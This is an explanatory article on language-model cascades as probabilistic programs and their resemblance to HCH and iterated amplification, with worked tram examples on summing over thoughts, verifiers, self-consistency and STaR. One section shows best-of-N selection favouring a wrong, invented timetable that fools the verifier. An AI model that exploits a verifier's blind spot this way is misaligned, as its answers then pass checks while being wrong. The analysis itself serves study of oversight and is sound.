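# Language-model calls composed as probabilistic programs, and how closely they resemble Humans Consulting HCH

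## Two ways of building a large answer from small ones

A language model cascade is a computer program that calls a language model several times, feeds the text from one call into the next, and treats each piece of text as a random quantity. Researchers at Google described cascades in 2022. HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH") is an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with help from copies of themselves, each of whom has the same help. It dates from 2016 and belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Both build the answer to a large question from answers to smaller ones, and either can be drawn as a tree with the original question at the top.

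A language model, trained on a large body of text, takes an opening string (the prompt) and assigns a probability to every string that could come next. For a prompt that asks for the capital of Australia, a model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06. Sampling from the model means drawing one string at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt can yield different strings on different runs. A model call is one such run, which takes a prompt and returns a sampled string. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022) write the distribution as p(A | Q, θ), where Q is the question, A the answer and θ the model's parameters. Adding a few worked examples D to the prompt changes the distribution to p(A | Q, D, θ) without changing θ, so one model can do many different jobs depending on its prompt. They define a cascade as a probabilistic program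 (a program that draws some of its values at random and can take others as observed) with string-valued variables sampled from a language model. In a small cascade, one call writes out some reasoning about the question, and a second call reads that reasoning and writes the answer.

### A machine that answers as its user would

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano first posted the definition of HCH on 29 January 2016 and posted it again in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018). He asks the reader to imagine a man named Hugh with access to a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on.

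The circularity is deliberate, and a little notation makes it easier to handle. Let H(Q, M) be the answer Hugh gives to question Q when he may put questions of his own to a machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which

M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q.

This equation is guaranteed to define a single machine only if every chain of sub-questions ends. To be definite, it must also specify which human is used and how long each copy has to think, as Rafael Harth pointed out in a comment on Christiano's post. Harth also noted that time has to stop for each human while the copies below are working. Nobody could build this machine, even with a supply of human copies.

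*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a city's public transit system. Suppose Hugh finds this question too big to answer directly. He asks the machine which design is more useful, which costs more in total, and what could go wrong with each. A separate copy of Hugh takes each question. The copies working on usefulness and risk answer straight away. The copy working on cost finds its question still too big, so it splits it into construction costs, maintenance costs, and costs that don't appear in a budget, such as disruption and the effect on the landscape. Three more copies answer those, perhaps by looking at comparable projects, and the cost copy combines their replies into one answer for Hugh. Hugh then reads the answers to his three questions and decides between the designs.

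Seven people worked on the question, or one person seven times, and each is a node of the tree. Hugh never saw the construction estimates, and the copy who produced them for the two designs need not have known that anyone was looking into usefulness or risk. Much of the work was combining the answers, which required value judgments, such as how much a cheaper system now is worth against higher upkeep later, or what level of risk a city should accept. In HCH those judgments are Hugh's at every node, because everyone else in the tree is a copy of him.

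Christiano wanted HCH to specify precisely what a person would conclude after thinking a question through for as long as it took. A snap opinion about a transit system, or about what an AI should do, is a poor guide to that conclusion. He called HCH the best way then available to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

Estimates of how much such a tree could accomplish are guesses. A commenter, cousin_it, asked about a limited version with ten levels, in which each person has one day and may ask ten questions of the level below. That comes to 1,111,111,111 days of work, or about three million years. Christiano guessed that this was roughly enough to go from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least in a strengthened version of the scheme, but conceded that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it objected that one day is too short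 even to become fluent in calculus. This objection seems serious because, although three million years is ample time for physics, an understanding that takes one person several months to acquire may not be divisible among people who each have one day.

### Weak and strong HCH

In the original version, which alignment researchers now call weak HCH, each consultation consists of one question and one answer. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that studied schemes of this kind, shows how this restriction limits what workers can do. In its example, a worker has 15 minutes to find 351 × 5019. The worker can ask other workers for 300 × 5019 and the remaining pieces, then add up the replies. But a worker who has to sort a list of a million items cannot even read the question in the time allowed.

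The remedy is a pointer, a short label that stands for a piece of data. A worker can open the label to see the data or pass it on unopened. The next worker then sees the multiplication as "what is the first thing times the second thing?" and can pass both labels on without looking at the numbers. Pointers can also stand for other workers, a step Ought credits to Christiano's later proposal, Strong HCH. When Hugh sends a message to a copy, he gets back a reply and a pointer to that copy as it is after the exchange. The old pointer still works, so he can return to the earlier state and ask something different.

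In the transit example, strong HCH would let Hugh go back to the copy who handled costs and ask how the answer changes if interest rates double, without that copy having to start over. He could also give the copy working on risks a pointer to the one working on costs. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes the same distinction more formally. In weak HCH, questions and answers are finite strings of natural language, short enough for the human to handle. Strong HCH also lets them include pointers to any amount of text, which may itself contain pointers.

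### HCH with a predictor in place of the human

Since no machine imitates anyone perfectly, Christiano also defined versions that someone might build, using a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner or a prediction market. The most relevant version here is HCH^P, which is a prediction algorithm P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCH^P. In the notation above, HCH^P(Q) is P's prediction of H(Q, HCH^P).

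Christiano warned that HCH^P is totally different from P's prediction of HCH. In HCH^P, the predictor works at every node. If it wrongly predicts what Hugh would say about maintenance costs, the predicted Hugh one level up works from that mistake, which may grow at higher levels. To predict HCH itself, P would have to forecast the perfect tree's verdict in a single step, by any method. It might, for instance, rely on a tendency among thoughtful people to favor the cheaper design, without splitting the question into parts. Christiano expected HCH^P to make worse predictions but be easier to implement. One reason it would be easier is that people can collect examples of a human answering questions with a real machine's help, whereas nobody has ever seen an answer from HCH.

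In the same comment, Harth described how to reach HCH^P in stages. Stage zero is P's learned prediction of the human working alone, and each later stage needs another round of training on top of the one before. The full HCH^P is the limit of infinitely many rounds, so real systems can only approach it, too.

Christiano hoped that such a system would be as capable as P and faithful to the human's enlightened judgment, but said he did not know whether it would be either. By construction, it cannot be more capable than P, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable. The two hopes can also conflict, because a cautious Hugh who refuses to rely on answers he finds suspicious loses some of the tree's capability, while a less cautious Hugh may reach conclusions that are no longer really his.

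### Training toward the limit

Iterated amplification is a training scheme that approaches HCH in steps. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert H and a question-answering model X, which at first answers at random. In the amplification step, H takes a question, puts a fixed number of sub-questions to copies of X one after another, and uses their answers to compose an answer to the original question. This team of H and the copies of X is written Amplify^H(X). In the step alignment researchers call distillation, X trains on the team's questions and answers until it can give similar answers alone. At the beginning, H gets nonsense back and can answer only questions that need no help, so X learns those. H can then answer questions that need one more level of splitting, X learns those in turn, and the process repeats, with the team always slightly better than X. *An overview of 11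 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the imitation-based version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering with access to M. If that training succeeded perfectly, M(Q) would equal H(Q, M) for every Q, and M would be HCH. The finished model does not contain the tree, and may reach its answers in a quite different way.

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, all much simpler than transit planning, and a hand-coded algorithm took the part of the human. In one problem, the model had to work out where an item ends up after a shuffle is repeated up to 63 times. The algorithm splits the question for ten shuffles into two smaller ones, where the item is after five shuffles and where an item starting from there is after five more. The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as it did from correct answers.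 It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, compared with tens of millions of examples for ordinary training. These results are decent evidence that the training loop is stable, but the paper acknowledges that they don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems.

That second issue is called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into many small and mostly independent ones. Ought uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break up a task. HCH is factored cognition in which every worker can delegate as much as they like, with no limit on the total number of workers.

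### Why the comparison arose in 2022

The 2018 model could not have processed the transit question, because its vocabulary had only 10 to 30 symbols. By 2022, language models could follow an instruction in ordinary English, such as a request to compare the upkeep of two rail lines, and give a usable answer without being trained for that task. Researchers had also begun to split reasoning between calls. In one system that Dohan and colleagues discuss, the first call selects the relevant facts from a list and the second draws an inference from them. Other systems use a separate model to check whether the reasoning is valid. A programmer could now write a tree of questions with a model call at each node where HCH has a human, and run it. Such a tree fits the definition of a cascade, which may contain loops, branches and recursion.

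Ought was interested in the same possibility for safety reasons. If a model reasons in many small steps written in plain language, people can supervise the steps as well as the final answer. Ought describes factored cognition as a prerequisite for this kind of supervision.

Dohan and colleagues put existing prompting methods into one probabilistic framework. They do not mention HCH, but their paper has two connections to alignment research. They cite *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, for the suggestion that explicit hidden variables could make advanced AI safer and easier to interpret. They also thank Andreas Stuhlmüller, among others, for helpful discussions, but what they discussed is not on record, so this is weak evidence of any influence from HCH.

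Stuhlmüller had, however, worked on both sides of the comparison. ML Anthology's *Stuhlmueller, Andreas* lists two 2011 papers on probabilistic programs, one on implementing languages for them and one on efficient inference in them, both co-authored with Noah Goodman. Stuhlmüller later joined Goodman's laboratory at Stanford and, according to Ought, co-created WebPPL, a programming language for probabilistic machine learning. After Stanford, Stuhlmüller cofounded Ought, which, according to Foresight Institute's *Andreas Stuhlmüller*, explored factored cognition and the supervision of reasoning steps as approaches to alignment.

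## How a chain of model calls defines a distribution over strings

A question-answering cascade with one intermediate step takes only a few lines of Python. Apart from the comments after the # signs, this is how Dohan and colleagues write it:

```python
def qta():
    q = yield S('question')              # the question
    t = yield S('thought', question=q)   # some reasoning about it
    a = yield S('answer', question=q,    # an answer that draws on
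                thought=t)               # both earlier texts
    return a
```

The three statements that contain S are sampling statements. S stands for the language model, treated as a distribution over strings. The first item in its brackets names the new variable, and any further items are texts that go into the prompt. The second statement builds a prompt from the question, runs the model until a stopping rule ends the string, and stores the result as t. The third does the same with a prompt that contains both the question and the thought. The first statement includes no text for the prompt, so the model would generate a question of its own, but normally the user fixes the question when starting the program. The user can also supply worked examples, which S adds to the prompts.

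In Python, "yield" makes a function pause, pass a value to the code running it, and wait for a reply. Here the function passes out a request for a string and gets a string back. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) describes the same arrangement in general terms. It treats a probabilistic program as a deterministic computation that stops at every random choice, where a separate controller picks the value and sends it back. This lets a programmer change how the values are picked without rewriting the program. The simplest controller draws each value from the model in the order of the statements. Statisticians call this ancestral sampling, because each variable is drawn after its "ancestors" (the variables it depends on).

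### From the code to a joint distribution

One run of the program with a fixed question Q gives one thought T and one answer A, and another run may give a different pair. The program therefore assigns a probability to every possible pair of strings, and the code shows how to work it out. For a particular pair to come up, the model must first write T after a prompt containing Q, which has probability p(T | Q). It must then write A after a prompt containing Q and T, which has probability p(A | T, Q). Multiplying the two gives the joint distribution:

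p(T, A | Q) = p(T | Q) p(A | T, Q)

This is the product rule, which holds for any two random quantities. The program specifies each factor as the probability that an actual model gives to a string after a known prompt.

A model that writes its reasoning and its answer in one continuous string fits the same formula, since the text it has already written becomes part of its input. The programmer can treat the result as one variable or two. Making the reasoning a separate variable lets the program inspect it or send it to another call. Dohan and colleagues mention two existing ways to make a model write out its reasoning. The scratchpad method trains the model further on examples of written-out reasoning, and chain-of-thought prompting puts the examples in the prompt.

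The formula also depends on which texts the programmer lists in each statement. If the programmer left the question out of the third statement, the second factor would become p(A | T). The question could then affect the answer only through the thought, so the answer would be independent of the question given the thought.

The formulas for cascades assume that calls exchange plain strings, and engineers can break this assumption without noticing. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a system that stores the model's internal encoding of each message and reuses it in later calls, which is faster than encoding the text again. The diagram of the cascade stays the same, but an encoding may carry information about earlier messages that the text does not contain. A later call can then depend on texts that the program never passed to it.

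### Adding up the thoughts

A user often wants only the answer, and the same answer can follow many different thoughts. Each run contains exactly one thought, so these possibilities do not overlap and their probabilities add:

p(A | Q) = Σ_T p(A | T, Q) p(T | Q)

Suppose we ask a model how long a tram takes to go from the first stop to the last on a line with 12 stops, if neighboring stops are two minutes apart. The right answer is 22 minutes. Suppose also, unrealistically, that the model can write only one of two thoughts before it answers. With probability 0.6, it writes that one should multiply the number of stops by two minutes, and then it answers 22 half the time and 24 the other half. With probability 0.4, it writes that 12 stops have 11 gaps between them, and then it answers 22 nine times out of ten.

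| Thought | Probability of the thought | Thought and right answer | Thought and wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stops by two minutes | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 |
| Twelve stops have eleven gaps | 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| Either | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

Summing over the thoughts gives the right answer a probability of 0.66. If the program followed only the likelier thought, the probability would be 0.5.

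With real models, the full sum has too many terms to compute. If a thought were 50 words long and each word came from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^200 candidates. According to Dohan and colleagues, the most common approach is to search for the single most probable thought and use it in place of the sum. In the tram example this lowers accuracy, because the model's most common line of reasoning is also its less reliable one. If the two success rates were swapped, it would raise accuracy, since the full sum would give 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74 and the more probable thought alone would give 0.9. In both cases, using one thought misstates how often the program would give each answer.

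Sampling avoids the sum altogether. Each run follows one thought, but over many runs the two thoughts turn up in the proportions 0.6 and 0.4, and about 66% of runs end in the right answer. With 100 runs, the observed share would fall within about ten percentage points of that figure roughly 95% of the time. (Self-consistency, another method that fits the framework, samples several thoughts and keeps the most common answer.)

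*PPDL* (Mandel, Baudart and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent language for programs of this kind. It defines a program's distribution by running the program N times, giving each run a weight, and letting N grow without limit. If the program contains no statements that score its runs, the weights are equal and the distribution is the long-run share of each output. One of the paper's examples is structured like the question, thought and answer program, with a first call that writes a plan in English for a piece of code and a second that writes the code. But PPDL by default puts everything that came before into each new prompt, whereas the programmer of a cascade specifies which texts each call receives.

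### When the text decides how long the program runs

The small program above corresponds to a directed graphical model with an arrow from Q to T and arrows from Q and T to A. Each node is a random variable, and the arrows into it come from the variables it directly depends on. One can draw this diagram before running the program.

That stops working if the program keeps asking for more thoughts until the model writes that it has finished. Some runs would contain two thoughts and others nine, so the number of variables would depend on the variables' values. van de Meent and colleagues give a numerical example of the same difficulty. Their program draws a whole number c from a Poisson distribution, which gives every whole number some probability, then flips c coins and counts the heads. Although every run flips finitely many coins, a diagram with a node for each coin the program might flip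 would need infinitely many nodes, so no computer could store it.

A cap on the number of rounds makes a finite diagram possible again. With at most five rounds, one could draw all five and mark the ones a given run doesn't use, which would be clumsy but would work. Strictly speaking, ordinary graphical models fail only when a loop or recursion has no fixed limit. *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, by Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, describes probabilistic programs as strictly more general than directed graphical models because programs can have dynamic, unbounded and recursive structure.

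The solution is to assign probabilities to runs. Any run that ends has drawn a finite list of values, and that list is its trace. Wingate and Weber (2013), in *Automated Variational Inference in Probabilistic Programming*, write the values as x_1, …, x_T, where T is now the number of random choices in the run. Leaving out some notation for parameters, the probability of a trace is

p(x) = ∏_t p_t(x_t | h_t)

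where h_t is the history, meaning everything drawn before step t. For the question, thought and answer program with a fixed question, the list has two entries and the formula reduces to the product p(T | Q) p(A | T, Q). For a program with a stopping decision, the decision is one more entry in the list and contributes one more factor. Nobody has to know the length of the list in advance, because the run itself determines which statements get executed.

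*A New Approach to Probabilistic Programming Inference* (2015) represents all the possible runs of a program as a tree that branches at every random choice. One run follows one path from the root to a leaf, and the other paths are runs that might have happened instead. This tree is easy to confuse with a tree of questions like the one in HCH, where all the nodes do their work in the same run and pass answers up to the top.

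Traces also need a way to tell values apart, because a statement inside a loop may run many times. Van de Meent and colleagues give each random choice an address similar to a stack trace, which records the current line of a program and the chain of function calls that led to it. In a cascade, the name in the first position of S is supposed to identify the value, and Dohan and colleagues say that it should be unique. Yet some of their printed loops use the same name in every round, so something else, such as a round number, would have to distinguish the entries. Their program for the game of twenty questions does put the round number into the name.

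### Selection-inference

Selection-inference, the fact-selecting system that Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins published in 2022, is the clearest case of model text controlling the length of a run. Dohan and colleagues write it as a loop with three calls per round and one call after the last round.

| Call | Text in its prompt | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The facts, all earlier deductions and the question | Facts to use in this round |
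| Inference | The selected facts only | A new deduction |
| Stop | The question and all deductions so far | "Yes" if the loop should end |
| Answer | The question and all deductions | The final answer |

Suppose the program starts with three facts: express trams do not stop at Mill Street, tram 7 is an express tram, and the hospital's only stop is Mill Street. The question is whether tram 7 stops at the hospital. In the first round, the selection call picks the first two facts, and the inference call returns "Tram 7 does not stop at Mill Street". The stop call returns "no". In the second round, the selection call picks this deduction and the third fact, and the inference call returns "Tram 7 does not stop at the hospital". The stop call returns "yes", and the answer call returns "No".

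This run made seven model calls, and its trace has seven sampled strings in addition to the facts and the question. A run of n rounds makes 3n + 1 calls. Write F for the facts, and C_k, I_k and H_k for the selection, the inference and the stop reply in round k. The probability of a trace with n rounds is then

p(trace | F, Q) = [∏_{k=1}^{n} p(C_k | F, I_1…I_{k−1}, Q) p(I_k | C_k) p(H_k | Q, I_1…I_k)] × p(A | Q, I_1…I_n)

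The probability of the answer "No" is the sum of the probabilities of all traces that end in "No", however many rounds they took. The same rule applied in the two-thought example, where all traces were the same length.

The program allows at most five rounds, so a run makes between 4 and 16 calls. If the stop call returned "yes" half the time regardless of what the model had deduced, half of all runs would take one round, a quarter two, an eighth three, a sixteenth four, and the remaining sixteenth five. A good stop call would depend heavily on the deductions. In the tram example, it should rarely return "yes" after the first round, when nothing has connected tram 7 to the hospital.

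The inference call never receives the question, so only the selection call's choice of facts can slant a deduction toward a convenient answer. The answer call does not receive the original facts, so any information the answer requires from them must appear in a deduction. A fact that no round selected is lost unless the model already knows it.

Control is also divided fairly strictly between the programmer and the model. The programmer set the order of operations, which is selection, then inference, then a decision about whether to stop. The model determines the content of each step and, up to the cap, the number of steps.

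The published code for this example is a sketch and would not run as printed. The line with the stop call lacks "yield", so the program would compare an unsampled distribution with "yes". The two would never match, and the loop would always continue to the fifth round. The code also refers to a variable "question" that it has stored as "q". These look like slips, since a comment in the code describes the loop as depending on the model's output and, according to the text, the stopping point can be random.

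Another weakness, harder to fix, is that nothing in the program forces the selection call to return facts from the list. The model might invent a false statement, such as that tram 7 is a local tram, and the inference call would use it as a premise. *Type-Compliant Adaptation Cascades* (2025) partly fixes this by attaching a type to each step's output and giving zero probability to any output that breaks the type's rules. For example, a programmer could require the selection to be a list of fact numbers, which would rule out invented facts but not irrelevant ones. The paper also treats the whole workflow as one probabilistic program with small trainable modules at its steps, and trains them together so that the workflow gives high probability to the training data. Because the data usually lacks the intermediate texts, this training again relies on the sum over hidden strings.

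A step can also call a tool, such as a calculator or a web browser, instead of a model. The program passes the result on as text, and the tool call is one more kind of node.

### Forerunners

Researchers had put language models inside probabilistic programs before 2022. *Leveraging Unstructured Statistical Knowledge in a Probabilistic Language of Thought* (Lew, Tessler and colleagues, Cognitive Science Society conference, 2020) added two operations to Gen, a probabilistic programming language. One uses the language model XLNet to fill a gap in a sentence with a single word. The other draws a plausible quantity for a noun, such as a price in dollars, using a database of numbers collected from the web.

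Their shopping program shows how the parts combine. XLNet first supplies the kind of store, s. The program then draws the number of items, n, from a Poisson distribution with mean 3. For each item, XLNet supplies a word o_i that fits the store, and the second operation supplies a price c_i. The joint distribution is

p(s, n, o, c) = Poisson(n; 3) × f(s) × ∏_i f(o_i | s) q(c_i | o_i)

where f is the probability that XLNet gives to a word in the relevant sentence and q is the price distribution. This already has most of what defines a cascade, including a number of model calls that varies from run to run. Here, however, a conventional random number sets how many calls there are, while in selection-inference the model's own text decides. The XLNet outputs are also single words, too short to hold a line of reasoning.

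Lew and colleagues wanted to model how people reason from common sense. They gave 113 participants puzzles such as naming an object in a given room based on its price, its weight or both. For a kitchen item costing $50, their program suggested a kettle, a saucepan and a mixer. Overall, the programs matched the spread of people's answers more closely than language models alone did. This supports combining explicit structure with a language model's knowledge, at least for the weaker models of 2020. Dohan and colleagues do not cite this work.

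They cite a second forerunner, which came from research on software design and did not use probability. In *PromptChainer*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) built a visual editor in which users draw boxes for model calls and connect the output of one to the input of the next. They had proposed chaining model calls in earlier work, and they intended the editor to help people build their own chains. Some boxes sort inputs, so that a music chatbot can first check whether a message is about music and then send it down the right branch. Others run ordinary code, call outside services, or let a person edit a text before it moves on. One participant in their study used an editing box to choose one of three story outlines and improve it before the model expanded it into paragraphs.

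The study is too small to show how well chaining works in general. It had four participants, all of whom worked at Google, and their chains averaged 5.5 boxes. But the design work before it revealed two problems with chains. A small change to a prompt could turn a short phrase into a numbered list, which the next step could not read, and a bad output early in the chain could spoil everything after it. In cascade terms, both problems involve a random string whose value affects the distribution of every later string. Wu and colleagues addressed them with testing tools, such as breakpoints where a user could correct a text by hand. The 2022 cascades paper thanks three members of the PromptChainer team for discussions.

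Dohan and colleagues coined the term "language model cascades", but engineers also use "cascade" for the unrelated practice of sending easy inputs to a cheap model and only the hard ones to an expensive model.

Credit for the idea is still somewhat unsettled. Mandel and colleagues describe PPDL as the first probabilistic programming language for flows of language-model calls. That is hard to accept, because in their 2022 cascades paper Dohan and colleagues had already built a probabilistic language inside Python whose programs make several model calls and can treat any of the resulting strings as observed. The PPDL paper does not cite the cascades paper, though it goes well beyond it in its formal definitions and experiments.

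### What the 2022 paper claims for itself

Dohan and colleagues call their work, which they presented at a workshop, a position paper. The main support for its common framework is that existing methods fit into it, which the paper shows with short programs. Its one experiment, a preliminary test on the game of twenty questions, provides little evidence about whether thinking in terms of cascades leads to better systems.

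The paper also states that a cascade "supports arbitrary control flow and recursion". Its printed programs use only plain sequences and loops, some of which can stop early, and none contains a function that calls itself. The claim is still believable, because cascades are Python functions, which can call themselves, and recursion is routine in other probabilistic languages.

Goodman and colleagues give an example of recursion in Church, a language designed for such models. A function returns a person's eye color. With probability 0.1 it picks blue or brown at random. Otherwise it picks one of the person's parents and calls itself to find that parent's eye color. They describe this as false but perhaps intuitive biology. The definition takes only a few lines but covers family trees of any depth. It also stores each person's result, because a second call for the same person would otherwise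 make a new random draw and might return a different color.

A recursive cascade would follow the same pattern: a function would take a question and call itself on smaller questions. Dohan and colleagues did not write one, and in all their examples the programmer fixes the sequence of steps beforehand. They suggest future work could search automatically for a program that solves a given task.

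## Conditioning on a good outcome, which HCH does not do

A chain of model calls runs forward, with each call receiving text that earlier calls wrote, and a programmer could build one without thinking about probability. Treating the chain as a probabilistic program adds a way to fix the value of a late variable and infer what the other variables probably were, which plain chaining lacks. For example, the programmer could fix a verdict on the reasoning as good and infer what the model writes in the runs that get that verdict.

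### A verdict as an observed variable

A verifier is a model that judges whether a piece of reasoning is valid. Adding one to the question, thought and answer program takes one more statement:

```python
v = yield S('verdict', question=q, thought=t,
            obs='valid')   # fix the verdict, don't sample it
```

Dohan and colleagues use the "obs" argument to mark a variable as observed. The program no longer samples a verdict, because the verdict is set to "valid". The probability that the language model gives "valid" after a prompt with the question and the thought determines how much the run counts.

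The same idea works for a chain of N thoughts with a verdict after each one. Writing V_t = 1 for "thought t is valid", the distribution of the answer is

p(A | Q, V_1…V_N = 1) ∝ Σ_{T_1…T_N} [∏_{t=1}^{N} p(T_t | T_1…T_{t−1}, Q) p(V_t = 1 | T_1…T_t, Q)] × p(A | T_1…T_N, Q)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The right-hand side gives every possible answer a score, and dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities. The formula is the ordinary sum over thoughts with each term multiplied by its verdict factors, so a chain counts for little if the verifier would almost certainly reject even one of its steps.

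In the tram example, the model's first possible thought was to multiply the number of stops by two minutes, which gave the right answer with probability 0.5. The second was to count the gaps between stops, which gave the right answer with probability 0.9. Suppose a verifier passes the first thought with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8.

| Thought | Probability | Chance of passing | Thought and pass | Thought, pass and right answer |
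|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stops by two minutes | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| Twelve stops have eleven gaps | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.288 |
| Either | 1.0 | | 0.44 | 0.348 |

The simplest way to condition on a pass is rejection sampling. The program runs forward, samples a verdict like any other string, and discards the run if the verdict is bad. In this example, it keeps 44% of runs, and about 79% of those (0.348 / 0.44) have the right answer, compared with 66% of all runs. The model is unchanged, but the better thought appears in 73% of the kept runs, compared with 40% of all runs.

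A program can also keep every run and weight it by its probability of passing, which is called importance sampling. Out of 100 runs, about 60 would have a weight of 0.2 and 40 a weight of 0.8, and the weighted share of right answers would again be 79%. This avoids discarding runs at random, but the main difficulty remains that long chains rarely pass every test. If five steps each passed with probability 0.44, independently of one another, only one run in 61 would pass all five. With importance sampling, a few runs would hold nearly all the weight.

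### When the verifier is wrong

All of this depends on the verifier. If it scored the two thoughts the wrong way round, passing the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, the program would keep 56% of its runs and only 56% of those would be right, which is worse than having no verifier.

A blind spot in an otherwise good verifier is harder to notice. Suppose that in 1% of runs the model quotes a timetable it has invented, which always leads to a wrong answer and always passes the verifier. The other two thoughts share the remaining 99% in the same proportions as before. The effect depends on whether the program conditions on a pass or samples several runs and takes the one with the highest chance of passing, a method known as best-of-N. Dohan and colleagues give the formula for conditioning, but when they explain why a verifier is useful, they describe ranking the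 samples and picking the top one.

| Method | Chosen runs with the invented timetable | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 1% | 65% |
| Conditioning on a pass | 2% | 77% |
| Best of 10 | 10% | 81% |
| Best of 100 | 63% | 33% |
| Best of 400 | 98% | 2% |

Best-of-10 does better than conditioning because it nearly always finds a run that counts the gaps. But with 400 samples, at least one run almost certainly contains the invented timetable, and best-of-400 selects that run.

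Conditioning on an event of probability p can make any run at most 1/p times as likely. With a pass rate of about 0.45, this limit is a factor of 2.2, which the invented timetable reached. Best-of-N can make a run up to N times as likely. These factors roughly measure optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure favors whatever the verifier accepts. Conditioning applies little pressure only if runs pass often, since a verifier that passes one run in a million allows a millionfold increase.

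Real verifiers show the same rise and fall, though less dramatically. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, and used it to pick the best of many. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem, then started to fall. The paper's explanation is that a larger search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly. Taking a vote among the few highest-ranked solutions improved accuracy further, and with 100 candidates, voting among the top three to five worked best.

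When a question is hard, a larger share of the solutions that pass the verifier are wrong. Let α be the chance that the model solves a question, ε the chance that the verifier passes a wrong solution, and ρ the overall pass rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of passing solutions that are wrong as (1 − α)ε/ρ. Suppose the verifier passes every right solution and 5% of wrong ones. Then about 5% of passing solutions are wrong for a question the model solves half the time, and 83% are wrong for a question it solves once in a hundred attempts. When human experts checked solutions that had passed, the share of wrong ones rose with the number of attempts needed. Language models acting as judges underestimated that share.

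A verifier's error rate therefore depends on what it is checking. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) recommends measuring it again whenever the model that generates the solutions changes, and warns against assuming that a majority vote of several judges will approach the truth.

### Voting without a verifier

Self-consistency needs no verifier. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 lines of reasoning for each question and took the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM 540B model had an accuracy of 56.5% with a single line of reasoning that always took the most likely next word, and 74.4% with self-consistency.

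The samples estimate the sum over thoughts, and the vote picks the answer with the largest total. This is not conditioning, because no variable is fixed to a desired value, but it still tends to select the answer the model is most likely to give, whether or not that answer is right. In the original tram example, each run is right with probability 0.66, and a vote among 40 runs would be right about 97% of the time. If each run were right with probability 0.4 and otherwise gave the same wrong answer, the vote would be right only about 7% of the time.

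It also requires answers that a program can compare, such as travel times. Forty essays on a city's transit plans would all be different, so there would be no matching answers to count. Wang and colleagues note that the method could extend to open-ended text if there were a good way to tell whether two texts agree.

They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its reasoning, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. They suggest this is why earlier researchers trained separate verifiers. The result is decent evidence that, at least for models of that time, the probability a model assigns to a text is a poor substitute for judging whether the text is correct.

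### Training on thoughts that ended well

Training data often includes the right answer to each question but no reasoning. One can then treat the answer as the observed variable and the thought as the unknown. STaR, short for "Self-Taught Reasoner", does roughly this. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a loop with four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes a thought and an answer for every training question.
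2. Where the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer given as a hint.
3. The program keeps the thoughts that led to right answers and removes the hints.
4. The original model trains on what remains, and the loop starts again with the newly trained model.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, a model with 6 billion parameters reached 72.5% this way. A model 30 times larger, trained directly on the answers, got 73.0%. On adding numbers of up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training without written reasoning.

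Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a stochastic form of expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting a model when some of the data is missing. The method alternates between filling in the missing values using the current model and refitting the model to the completed data. In STaR, the missing values are the thoughts. Sampling thoughts until one leads to the known answer is rejection sampling, and the hint is a shortcut for questions where this fails.

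This reading idealizes the method somewhat. Zelikman and colleagues made one attempt per question in each round, always choosing the most likely next word, and described the procedure as an approximation to reinforcement learning. That approach gives hard questions less weight, because a question's influence on training is proportional to the model's chance of getting it right. A question the model solves half the time counts fifty times as much as one it solves 1% of the time. Expectation-maximization removes that factor by maximizing the average log-probability of the right answers.

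*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023), which Dohan coauthored, takes up this point and credits the cascades work for the idea of treating thoughts as hidden variables. Its method, TRICE, stores one thought for each training question. In each round, the current model writes a new thought, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the known answer. Training then makes the stored thoughts that lead to right answers more probable. The full version also uses the failed thoughts, in a correction term that makes training less noisy.

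They compared the methods on PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model, by tuning its prompt and leaving its weights alone. These are the accuracies without voting, with training that started from the model's own examples:

| Method | 27 hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE, full version | 72.8% | 74.7% |

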